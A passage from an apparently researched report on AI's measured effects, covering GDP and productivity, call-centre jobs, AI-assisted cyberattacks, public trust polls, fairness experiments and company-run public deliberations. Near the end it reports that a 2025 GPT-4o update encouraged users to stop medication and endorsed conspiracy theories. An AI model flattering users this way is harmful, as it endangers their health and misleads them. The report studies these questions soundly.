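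Expectations are much more optimistic. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), an OpenAI study of academics on a ChatGPT plan, reports that 98 per cent of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. They may well be right, but this is a forecast by the product's users and does not measure what the product has done.

### The American economy

National output should reflect gains that are too widely spread for trials to detect. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the American economy to compare output with and without the boom in data-centre construction. In the model, construction had raised GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or roughly $100 billion a year, by the third quarter of 2026. Including the effect of the accompanying rise in share prices, the gain was about 0.6 per cent.

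The effect was small because America imports most of the equipment. Spending on data centres had risen above its earlier trend by 1.3 per cent of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went abroad. Shareholders and foreign chip makers did well. The extra demand also pushed up interest rates, which hurts people who need a mortgage.

Furman's figure covers only the demand that the boom created, not any productivity gains from using AI. In the simulation, GDP would have risen just as much if the finished data centres had stood idle. Furman thinks productivity gains are beginning to appear, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He also warns in *What If?* that the Federal Reserve's model tends to show small responses and may understate some effects.

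Other economists have found little effect on productivity so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), concludes that the recent rise in productivity growth probably has causes older than generative AI. In July, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?"; Feng, 2026) quoted Furman's guess that AI had added perhaps half a percentage point in total since 2019. The economist Ilian Mihov told Feng that the figures for 2024 and 2025 showed no AI miracle.

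This is weak support for a developer's claim to have made the public richer. But GDP misses much of what people value, so this isn't evidence that AI is useless. GDP captures little of the benefit of finding a cancer early, or of free chatbot advice that saves someone an afternoon on a tax form.

### Call-centre jobs

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call-centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. Employment had fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after no year-on-year falls between 2009 and the peak. The firm also compared call-centre jobs with other office jobs in middle-income countries. The two grew in step until OpenAI launched ChatGPT, after which call-centre jobs stalled or declined while other white-collar work kept growing.

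This makes it less likely that a general slump was the cause. But something else could have affected call centres at about the same time, such as customers' growing preference for apps, and the comparison can't separate that from the effect of chatbots.

Some evidence instead shows call-centre work growing. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), by the economist J.C. Punongbayan, reports that Philippine contact centres and related businesses added about 60,000 workers in 2025, bringing the total to 1.68 million. Rogelberg, in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*, also describes fast growth in overseas call centres. Work may be moving to the Philippines from richer countries, where Revelio Labs says the decline began, but that doesn't fully reconcile the accounts. Punongbayan points out that a growing industry can still have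 lost jobs to AI, because it might have grown faster without AI.

The losses fall on people with few good alternatives. Revelio Labs found that only 10.8 per cent of the call-centre workers in middle-income countries who moved to other jobs found better-paid work, such as technical support or software. Half went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Employers gain from lower costs, and some of the remaining workers may gain too. Punongbayan cites a 2025 study in which AI assistance helped customer-support staff resolve 15 per cent more problems an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced.

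If chatbots did cause the decline, general-purpose language models probably contributed more than narrow tools did. That wouldn't show that the newest frontier systems were responsible, since an older and cheaper model can answer many routine questions about a late parcel.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence on cyberattacks is less rigorous, though the harm may be greater. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, but AI let them work faster, more cheaply and without tiring. The agency thought ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

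Businesses in Japan reported 830 cases of unauthorised access to personal data between 1 and 16 October, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). That is about 52 a day, compared with ten a day in September. Leaks since April have affected a cumulative 260 million people, about twice Japan's population, because many people were victims more than once. The count excludes financial and telecommunications firms, so the true total may be higher.

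It is less clear how much of the rise AI caused. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says attackers used AI tools in many of the cases, but the official count includes every kind of unauthorised access. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) reports a surge in breaches through outside suppliers, such as companies that send emails for others. One break-in at such a supplier could lead dozens of clients to file reports, so reports might rise faster than attacks.

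The criminals benefited most clearly, while most of the people whose data leaked had made no choice about any AI model. The British agency largely blamed the spread of ready-made hacking software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Open models are usually less capable than frontier systems, but resold access could include those systems. A developer that keeps its best model private may therefore prevent some attacks, but it can't stop criminals from using other developers' models.

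Defenders also use AI. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency's head as saying that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, and that the Linux project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month. These repairs are a benefit, but nobody can subtract the Japanese breaches from them to get a net figure, because a repair prevents harm only if an attacker would have found the flaw, and there is no record of attacks that never happened.

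### Crediting one release

Even a perfect measurement of AI's overall effects wouldn't show what a particular release added. The scientists in the Google survey estimated how much time they saved with AI, not how much of that saving came from the latest model. If they save seven hours a week with a new model and would have saved six with the previous one, the new release added one hour. A developer that cited all seven hours to defend the release would be overstating its benefit sevenfold. If a competitor already offered an equally good model, the release might have added almost nothing.

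When developers separately claim the benefits of their AI systems, their claims can also add up to more than the total benefit. Codreanu and colleagues found that language models and specialised scientific models complement each other. If a chemist needs one to write the code and the other to predict a molecule's shape, each developer can truthfully say that the discovery wouldn't have happened without its product. But an account of public benefit that credits each developer with the whole discovery would count it twice.

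The same difficulty protects developers from blame. When several open models would serve a criminal equally well, withdrawing any one of them might prevent no attacks, even though together they may have made thousands possible. Judging each release separately would then lead to the odd conclusion that none of them did any harm. A regulator can avoid that conclusion by assessing the releases together, but that would not measure the effect of one company's decision.

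Interruptions in service can partly solve this problem. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026, its customers had to use something else for up to three weeks. A researcher could compare their work before, during and after the gap to estimate what the model added over the next-best alternative. This would be better evidence about that release than any survey of AI in general. But three weeks is too short to reveal effects on wages or scientific progress, and the users' productivity would not measure anyone else's safety.

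### Catastrophes and power

An AI system can produce good results on average and still carry a small chance of disaster. About 53,000 women in the Swedish trial had AI-supported screening, so if the software had a fault that killed one woman in a million, the trial would have had only about a 5 per cent chance of including even one such death. Doctors can keep watching for such faults as millions more women are screened with the software, but there is no comparable series of cases for a catastrophe that affects a whole society.

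That gap can decide whether the total is positive. Suppose that AI's measured gains are worth 1 per cent of a country's annual output, and that a catastrophe would cost five years' output. A yearly chance of catastrophe of 1 in 500 would cancel the gains, while a chance of 1 in 5,000 would cancel only a tenth of them. A few years without a catastrophe can't show which figure is right, and neither can a developer's clean record. A benefit-based case for releasing a powerful general-purpose model therefore has to rely on experts' estimates of the risk, however good the measurements of everything else become.

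Effects on power are also hard to measure because there is no agreed unit for them. Furman calculates that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT launched. That figure shows who became richer, but not how much others now depend on those companies' decisions. Researchers could better estimate that dependence by counting the hospitals that would have to cancel appointments if one supplier withdrew its model. But even an exact count wouldn't settle how many cancers would have to be diagnosed earlier to make the dependence worth accepting.

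## Surveys of public trust in AI and its developers

Researchers have to ask patients whether they trust a supplier, because the number of hospitals that depend on it doesn't show this. The answers are evidence of the supplier's descriptive legitimacy, but not of whether its power is rightful.

The word "trust" can cover several attitudes. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, warns that writers often use "perception", "attitude", "opinion", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. A patient might trust a diagnostic program because it is accurate or because she trusts her hospital. She might trust the program but not its maker, or trust neither and rely on a regulator to oversee both.

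### Systems, developers and governments

Most Americans say they don't trust AI systems much. In a poll by YouGov (2026) on 13–16 February, 58 per cent trusted AI little or not at all, and 35 per cent trusted it at least a fair amount. Employees are a little more positive about AI at work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a University of Melbourne survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, in which 53 per cent of employees trusted AI for work purposes.

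Americans are also wary of the companies that develop and use AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February, 59 per cent had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 27 per cent trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the figure fell from 30 to 20 per cent. The Gallup figures cover businesses in general, including banks and supermarkets, and not only AI developers.

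Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025), a campaign group's poll of 2,257 likely voters on 24–25 November 2025, asked whether people trusted or distrusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety". Seventy per cent distrusted them and 12 per cent trusted them. The gap between this 70 per cent and the Pew survey's 59 per cent needn't mean that opinion changed, because the pollsters asked different people different questions. A voter might think a company fairly responsible in general but too hasty about safety. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), a one-question poll of Americans on 13 November, asked even more broadly about the leaders "of major AI companies", so people could answer with a chief executive's politics in mind.

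In Britain, three in five people don't like the large AI companies, according to Hale (2026), in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* reports that tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular. People can dislike AI companies and still believe they have a right to operate, just as many people who dislike gambling companies accept that a licensed one may trade.

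In the United States, trust in government is no higher. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in their government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. Many may have been judging whoever was in office. As the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share with little or no confidence fell from 70 to 61 per cent among Republicans and rose from 54 to 74 per cent among Democrats. Stanford HAI reports that 31 per cent of Americans trust their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 81 per cent in Singapore and a global average of 54 per cent.

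People may want AI to be regulated even if they distrust the regulator. Stanford HAI reports that 41 per cent of Americans thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, while 27 per cent thought it would go too far. In Britain, 66 per cent backed close regulation of AI firms even if it slowed innovation, according to King's College London.

### Expecting to benefit

Opinions about AI's benefits depend on where people are asked and whose benefit they are asked about. In spring 2025 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries. According to Stanford HAI, 59 per cent agreed that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52 per cent said such products made them nervous. Americans were more pessimistic in the February Pew survey, where 16 per cent expected AI to be good for society over the next 20 years and 40 per cent expected it to be bad. They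 were less pessimistic about its effect on themselves, which 23 per cent expected to be good and 31 per cent bad.

In British surveys, too, more people expect AI to benefit them than consider it positive for humanity. In June 2026, 36 per cent of adults in Great Britain told the Office for National Statistics that AI would benefit them (ONS 2026). The share who disagreed was 27 per cent, up from 20 per cent the previous August. King's College London surveyed 2,000 people in the United Kingdom from 16 to 22 April, and only 24 per cent agreed that AI was positive for humanity. Someone who saves time with a chatbot may well still expect it to put colleagues out of work.

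Concern about AI is also not quite the same as distrust, since a nurse who trusts an AI company completely might still be concerned about what criminals will do with its model. From 22 to 28 June, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life makes you feel". Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally, with a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points.

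### Four points in a month

Pew's figure for concern has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since 2023, but other measures have changed more quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) reports a survey from 1 to 5 October in which 46 per cent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45 per cent unfavourably, compared with 42 and 51 per cent in September.

Chance could explain some of this change. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error for a change between them would be about 4.4 points. The four-point rise in favourable views would be within that margin, but the six-point drop in unfavourable views would not.

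Republicans moved more than Americans as a whole, from an almost even split in September to 54 per cent favourable and 39 per cent unfavourable in October. President Trump's summit with technology companies a few weeks earlier may have influenced them, though most Americans had heard little or nothing about his arguments there. Republicans had been about as favourable in December 2025, so the October result looks more like a recovery from a drop in September than new enthusiasm.

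Swings like this are awkward for anyone who thinks public approval confers authority. If authority required more supporters than opponents, a company would have lacked it in September and narrowly gained it in October, even if its conduct hadn't changed.

### Using AI without trusting it

Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of American adults used chatbots in February 2026, up from 33 per cent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. Confidence in AI companies didn't rise with use. In YouGov's February poll, 63 per cent of Americans had used AI and 58 per cent trusted it little or not at all. Because these figures total 121 per cent, at least 21 per cent of Americans must have used AI despite having little or no trust in it.

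One explanation is that people can use a tool without relying on it much. A student may ask a chatbot for an outline and then check every fact. Others have little choice about using AI. Thirty-eight per cent of employed Americans used chatbots for work, and some of their employers probably expected it. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, which appear whether or not the reader wants them.

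Some uses of AI are better evidence of trust than others. Twenty-four per cent of Americans used chatbots to make or edit pictures and videos, and 20 per cent used them to get medical advice. Someone who follows a chatbot's medical advice is relying on it where a mistake could cause serious harm, whereas a bad picture does almost no harm. People seem to make this distinction themselves. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 72 per cent of American adults had used a major AI tool, but that people were far less comfortable with AI making decisions about them.

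Support for slowing AI development can be strongest among people who use AI heavily. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reports an online survey of 1,000 American adults on 18 August. Seventy-two per cent supported pausing or slowing AI development, rising to 78 per cent among people who used AI every day. The sample wasn't random, and Just Capital has a commercial interest in public concern because it sells companies information about how they measure up to public expectations. But Pew's surveys also show wariness among Americans under 30, a group that uses AI heavily. McClain and Park's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that the share of this group who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31 per cent in 2021 to 55 per cent in 2026.

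A developer that cites its number of users as proof of public trust is making a weak argument, for much the same reasons that mass use doesn't amount to consent. Use could still be evidence of trust if people knew they had good alternatives and kept choosing the same company for important tasks.

### Trusting the state but not AI

*Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* (Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen, 2026) tests the expectation that people who trust their institutions will also trust AI, since those institutions are supposed to keep it safe. It compares Denmark and Romania, which have the highest and lowest use of generative AI in the European Union. Its figures come from several surveys between 2024 and 2026.

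| Share of people who | Denmark | Romania |
|---|---|---|
| had used generative AI in the past three months | 48% | 18% |
| tended to trust their parliament | 67% | 25% |
| tended to trust their legal system | 90% | 45% |
| were willing to trust AI | 41% | 45% |
| thought current laws and safeguards for AI adequate | 36% | 47% |

Danes trusted their parliament and courts far more than Romanians did, but Romanians trusted AI slightly more. That small difference may not be real, because the AI figures come from the University of Melbourne survey's online panels of about 1,000 people in each country, and 56 per cent of the Romanian panel had degrees, compared with 45 per cent of the Danish panel.

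Confidence in the rules for AI may explain more about trust in AI than confidence in the state does. Across all the countries in the Melbourne study, trust in AI was most closely associated with confidence in AI developers and regulation, and much less with knowledge of AI. However, a strong association isn't surprising, because being confident that companies develop AI responsibly is close to trusting AI.

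A comparison of two countries can't establish a general rule, and national averages don't show whether the individual Danes who trust parliament also trust AI. The results also depend on the question asked. In a separate European survey, 86 per cent of Danes had a positive view of robots and AI at work, compared with 55 per cent of Romanians. Still, the two-country comparison suggests that governments can't count on their own good reputation to make people trust an AI system.

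### Distrusting the state and favouring AI

Some people might favour AI because they distrust existing institutions. If a town's housing officials take bribes, residents may prefer a program that can't be bribed. *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026) calls this the substitution pathway and contrasts it with a stewardship pathway, in which people favour AI because they trust institutions to manage it. The paper analyses answers from 40,960 people in 24 countries who were asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity.

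The idea that people who distrust institutions favour AI as a substitute remains a hypothesis, because the survey did not ask whether people wanted AI to replace officials. Flanders and Nungsari cite earlier research on content moderation in which people who distrusted humans sometimes trusted AI more, but their own results are mixed. They sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values. The group most favourable to AI, at 62 per cent, had relatively weak confidence in institutions, but a religious group with closer ties to institutions was almost as favourable, at 61 per cent. In two of the three sets of countries they compared, people with more confidence in institutions tended to be more favourable to AI. Optimism about science and technology in general was by far the best predictor of favourable views of AI.

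Even if substitution is common, the support is grudging. Residents who prefer the program to corrupt officials may still prefer honest officials to the program, and they haven't said that the company behind it should decide who gets a house.

### Polls on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence, cites polling in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or nobody should ever develop it. Five per cent backed the status quo of fast, unregulated development.

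The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superhuman AI under certain conditions and people who would never accept it, so it doesn't measure support for a permanent ban. The 5 per cent may be low partly because of the word "unregulated", since people content with present laws might not want to endorse development described that way. The other 31 per cent took neither position. The institute campaigns for a ban, so it has an interest in both figures.

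Pew has no such campaign, and in its February survey 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, 19 per cent thought the pace was about right, and 2 per cent thought it was too slow. The institute's wording therefore probably did not create the public's caution, although people can think AI is moving too fast without wanting to ban any of it.

Just Capital's description of a pause, "so that each model release could be evaluated more carefully", mentions a benefit but no drawback. Asked separately about drawbacks, 40 per cent of Americans said that losing technological or military dominance would be a major problem. Support for a pause might well have been lower if the question had mentioned both the benefit and this drawback.

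### Opinions about strangers

Many respondents to these polls may have barely formed an opinion. In August 2026 a CNBC poll asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs*, reports that 69 per cent didn't trust OpenAI's Sam Altman, while Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted, at 35 per cent. Yet in Navigator Research's October survey of all adults, 65 per cent were unfamiliar with Altman and 83 per cent with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Young people may know these men better than adults in general do, but some of the 69 per cent were probably expressing a view of technology bosses in general.

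How pollsters treat people without an opinion can also change the result. In the data that Flanders and Nungsari used, 57 per cent of those who judged AI good or bad for humanity judged it good. But about 12 per cent of people surveyed said they hadn't heard of AI and another 5 per cent didn't know, so only 47 per cent of all respondents judged AI good.

None of these questions is directly about whether a company has the right to release a powerful system, as a measure of descriptive legitimacy would need to be. Just Capital came closer by asking who should be responsible for monitoring AI safety. The most popular answer, at 23 per cent, was a federal agency like the one that approves medicines. Another 18 per cent chose an industry coalition, and 20 per cent weren't sure. Daily users preferred the industry coalition, at 29 per cent, although they were also the strongest supporters of a pause.

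## Experiments and public deliberations on acceptance of AI

A survey can show that people distrust an AI system without showing what would change their minds. Some may object to its results because they think it makes too many mistakes. Others may object to its procedure because no human takes part in its decisions or because they can't appeal them. Experiments can measure how much each objection matters.

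### How the experiments work

In a vignette experiment, each person is randomly assigned one version of a short story about a decision. For example, half might read that a bank clerk rejected a loan application, and the other half might read the same story with a computer program in place of the clerk. If the second group finds the decision much less fair, it is probably because a program made it.

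A conjoint experiment varies several features at once. Each person chooses between two systems with randomly assigned features, such as one that makes few errors but allows no appeal and one that makes many errors but allows appeals. Over thousands of choices the other features balance out, so researchers can compare how often people choose systems with and without an appeal. People who say that accuracy and fairness are both very important have to show which they would give up.

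The resulting average can be positive for a feature that most people oppose, because it reflects the size of each person's preference as well as its direction. Suppose that adding a human makes 60 of 100 people 10 percentage points less likely to choose a system and the other 40 people 50 points more likely. The average effect is 0.4 × 50 − 0.6 × 10 = 14 points in favour of the human, although most people would prefer the system without one.

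### One budget and three ways to decide it

In April 2019 the social scientists Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich ran an early vignette experiment with 572 members of a German volunteer panel. Everyone read about the European Union's annual budget and saw the same chart of its spending. One group read that EU politicians had decided the budget, another that an AI system had decided it alone, and a third that politicians had passed an AI system's proposals.

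On five-point scales, people rated the AI system deciding alone about half a point below the politicians for giving citizens a say. It scored about a third of a point lower for the fairness of the process and for how acceptable the decision was. When politicians had the final word, the gaps in fairness and acceptability almost disappeared, but the process still scored about a quarter of a point lower for giving citizens a say. (The politicians alone managed only 1.9 out of 5 on that question.)

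The spending was identical in all three versions, so it can't explain why people liked the AI system less. But they thought the AI system was less likely to achieve the budget's goals. Some may have rejected it because they expected worse results, not because they objected to the procedure.

In a follow-up study, *With AI through the energy crisis?*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) asked 1,205 Germans in the summer of 2022 about choosing sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed the sites using data that included local opinion, and in the other, a citizens' council proposed them. A regional authority made the final decision in both. People rated the AI version about 0.2 points lower for giving citizens a say, but the researchers detected no difference in ratings of the fairness of the process, the expected results or the acceptability of the decision.

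Lünich and colleagues point out that this doesn't isolate the effect of AI, because the AI version also lacked a council. The gap might have been smaller still if they had compared the AI system with ordinary planning by officials. They also found that people who favoured wind power tended to rate the process as fairer, whichever version they read. This suggests that people judge a procedure partly by whether they like the outcome they expect from it, so a high fairness rating may partly reflect support for wind power.

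### How much accuracy people would trade for transparency

Other German research found that results mattered much more than procedure. *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement* (2022) reports two conjoint experiments with more than 3,000 people in total. Participants made ten choices between two versions of an algorithm, with the option of having no algorithm. The algorithms predicted burglaries for the police or skin cancer for doctors. The versions differed in how many cases they detected, who could examine how they worked, whether the people concerned had a say in the design, and what they cost each household.

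The detection rate had by far the largest influence. People preferred a secret algorithm that predicted 10 of every 100 burglaries to having no algorithm, even if nobody outside the software company had any say in it. In the first experiment, transparency was worth about as much as a rise of 4.5 percentage points in the detection rate. In the second, it was worth about 4 points when detection rates were low and more than 6 points when they were between 85 and 95 per cent.

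The paper concludes that people will give up transparency for small gains in effectiveness, but these gains aren't obviously small. Raising the detection rate for burglaries from 5 to 9.5 per cent nearly doubles the number the police can anticipate. Raising the rate for skin cancer from 85 to 91 per cent cuts missed cancers from 15 in 100 to 9. Someone who requires a 40 per cent cut in missed cancers before giving up transparency seems to value it quite highly.

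People valued an algorithm about equally whether the police force had insight into it or independent experts had tested it thoroughly. This is more worrying, because independent experts are more likely to report a fault that would embarrass the police. If people don't notice the difference, an organisation can win almost as much acceptance with the weaker check.

The detection rate may also matter less when people decide whether to accept an algorithm at all than when they choose between two. A person may choose the more accurate of two police algorithms and still not want the police to have either. Among the 2,661 people in the second experiment, acceptance depended more on how much they trusted the organisation using the algorithm, and how much they cared about the problem, than on the algorithm's performance.

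### Why applicants want an appeal

American job seekers gave procedure more weight. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked each of 1,919 participants to choose eight times between systems that might judge their applications.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the chance that applicants choose it (percentage points) |
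|---|---|
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human makes the final decision, with AI screening or suggestions | 27.2 |
| Rejected applicants can have a human look again | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| The employer gives a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent auditor checks for bias | 6.8 |

Applicants valued human involvement about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. They valued the bias audit least, perhaps because an audit gives rejected applicants nothing they can use to challenge the decision.

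Wang and colleagues also investigated why people want an appeal. The value applicants placed on it hardly changed when the share of qualified applicants facing wrongful rejection rose from 10 to 30 per cent, and the researchers could rule out a change of more than three percentage points with reasonable confidence. If an appeal served only to correct mistakes, it should be worth much more at the higher rate. Applicants therefore seem to value it partly for its own sake, for instance because it is a respectful way to treat them.

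Another possible explanation is that applicants who see a high error rate doubt that the same employer's appeals will work any better. The experiment also gave them no information about how often appeals succeeded, and appealing had no downside for them, whereas a real appeal takes time and may fail.

Even so, within the range tested, fewer mistakes did not make people care less about being able to appeal. This is evidence against the view, which some developers or employers may hold, that better accuracy will eventually make procedure unimportant. The results may differ from the German ones partly because the job seekers imagined a system judging them personally, while most of the Germans could expect never to encounter the burglary algorithm.

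What people accept may also differ from what helps them. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers deferred to a program's recommendation, or made its decisions less accurate when they intervened. An employer could therefore make its hiring system more popular by adding a human reviewer, but reject more good applicants.

Acceptance of AI also depends on the task. Biały and colleagues describe a 2018 American experiment in which people judged human and algorithmic decisions to be about equally fair for mechanical tasks such as scheduling work. They also note that nearly all the evidence on whether citizens find algorithms fair comes from Western democracies.

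All these experiments measured reactions to imagined cases, with no real consequences for participants. The job seekers also had to pick one of the two systems even if they disliked both. Real applicants may put up with a system they object to, so applying for a job does not necessarily mean approving of how the employer hires. About 8 per cent of the job seekers doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but still intended to apply to employers that used it.

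### Fair treatment by someone with no right to decide

The best-known explanation for the value of procedure comes from the psychologist Tom Tyler, who found that people obey the law because they regard the authorities and their procedures as proper, and not only because they like the outcomes. Abiri summarises this work as showing that clear explanations help people accept unwelcome decisions when they suggest that the authority was neutral, listened to them and respected them. According to Wang and colleagues, having a say makes a decision seem fairer even when people are heard too late to change anything.

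A small experiment with an AI tool produced a similar result. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an AI interviewer that collects people's experiences of a policy issue, and a display that shows these experiences alongside predicted support for the policy. Among 181 participants, using the display increased trust, understanding of other people's views and the perceived legitimacy of decisions, even though everyone saw decisions that went against their preferences.

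The display made people more willing to accept a decision without giving them any more power over it. A display like this could be very useful to a town council that has to make an unpopular decision and wants the losing side to understand why, and just as useful to a company that wants to quieten its critics.

Tyler's findings don't settle whether a fair procedure can give a private developer authority it didn't already have. A court has a recognised right to decide cases, and fair treatment helps explain why people cooperate with it. But a driver would owe nothing to a stranger who fined her for bad parking, even if he listened politely and explained his reasons. Abiri raised the same problem about Meta's Oversight Board.

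Many people affected by a frontier system also never receive a decision they could appeal. Unlike a job applicant who gets a rejection letter, a patient whose hospital suffers an AI-assisted attack gets nothing from the model's developer. Only the procedure for deciding whether and how to release the model could give such patients a hearing.

### Public exercises run by AI companies

Several companies have invited the public to take part in decisions about AI. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public participation in AI governance, on Collective Constitutional AI. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* (Cohen and Suzor, 2024) reports that the company recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) describes the group as roughly representative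 of the American public. Anthropic removed duplicate rules, reworded some slightly and trained a research model on the result. It later used one of the rules to train a model that it released.

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes a rival method of public deliberation, argues that the participants didn't know enough about language models or the purpose of the task. It cites proposed rules such as "AI should be more convenient", which is too vague to train a model on. But another rule it cites, that the AI should say when it doesn't know something, is sensible, and people can propose it without technical training.

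Votes on rules record what people think, but not whether they would change their minds after hearing more. In deliberative polling, organisers test this by asking the same questions before and after a discussion. OpenAI's Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which began in 2023, funded experiments by ten teams around the world, with approaches ranging from deliberative polling to having communities test models for faults. OpenAI did not commit to following the teams' findings.

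Meta has organised Community Forums on AI, which it intends to be representative of the public. The forums inform the company's policies and product decisions, but Meta keeps the final say.

### Advice and the power to decide

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale called the Democracy Levels to measure how much power an organisation has handed over. They modelled it on the levels of automation for self-driving cars, which describe how much control has passed from the driver to the machine. For a company considering whether to release a model, the levels might work like this:

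| Level | What the public process does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The company decides alone |
| 1 | Informs the decision | A citizens' panel gives advice, which the company may ignore |
| 2 | Specifies the decision | The panel's decision takes effect unless the company changes or vetoes it under rules set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The company must follow the panel's decision if it is feasible |
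| 4 | Starts automatically | Every planned release triggers a binding decision |
| 5 | Governs itself | Public bodies also decide when panels meet and how they work |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at level 1 and say that Anthropic's exercise arguably belongs there too. The exercise could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had announced beforehand how it would edit, accept or reject the public's rules, and level 3 if it had made a binding promise to adopt them.

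A process can reach a high level without being democratic. Meta's Oversight Board operates at level 4 when it rules on individual posts, because its decisions bind the company, but Meta didn't design it to represent the public. The Community Forums aim to be representative but have no power. Ovadya and colleagues also warn against giving binding power to a process whose participants are poorly informed or unrepresentative, because the company would then have to carry out a bad decision.

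A company that promises in a blog post to treat a panel's decisions as binding can change its mind when the panel blocks a profitable release, so the framework also covers whether the company has bound itself legally or technically.

### Market research or first steps

The Odyssean Institute says OpenAI's programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good". Like market research, the programme gathered opinions from a representative group and left the company free to use whichever it liked. The institute adds that the experiments had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about releasing models.

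Cohen and Suzor put more emphasis on the company's control over the agenda. They cite interviews with AI practitioners which suggest that commercial laboratories prefer to hold quick consultations on narrow questions rather than involve the public when deciding what problem to solve. A company can ask people how a chatbot should discuss elections, for example, without asking whether it should release the chatbot. It can also leave out the questions most likely to interfere with its business, and then present the resulting agreement as the public's view.

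Ovadya and colleagues reply that these exercises are first steps. Companies and the organisations that run public deliberations need practice, they argue, and attempting too much at once can backfire. They would compare each exercise with what the company did before, and not with a perfect democracy. They also expect companies to act faster than governments and to know more about the systems in question. (Two of the paper's 14 authors worked at Meta.)

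This is a reasonable defence of a company's first forum, but it weakens if the fifth forum has no more power than the first. A company could strengthen it by stating in advance what would persuade it to make a forum's decisions binding rather than advisory. Ovadya and colleagues also tell companies that democratic processes would cost them much less than regulation or a forced break-up. That argument may interest executives, but it gives critics reason to suspect that a company will share power only as long as doing so keeps regulators away.

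In their framework, Ovadya and colleagues argue that the case for deciding democratically is strongest when a decision has substantial effects on outsiders who can't easily avoid them. One of their examples is the safety standard that a model must meet before release. A forum could consider that question after hearing from the developer, independent testers and people who might be harmed. This would be more ambitious than voting on how a chatbot should behave, and much closer to a decision about deployment.

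Cohen and Suzor want the public to be able to challenge companies outside these forums as well, which requires groups that can organise, independent sources of information and a separation of powers within AI governance. A patients' association with its own experts could then raise a danger the company had left off the agenda.

The public can also influence a system after its release. In April 2025, users complained that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o model encouraged people to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting such complaints systematically, as the United States does with suspected side effects of vaccines, so that a pattern of similar reports leads to action. This would help people whose problems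 are too dull or too rare to spread on social media. It would do less for patients whose records were leaked by attackers using AI, because they would probably not know that AI was involved, let alone which company's model to report.

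## Case records of developers' release decisions

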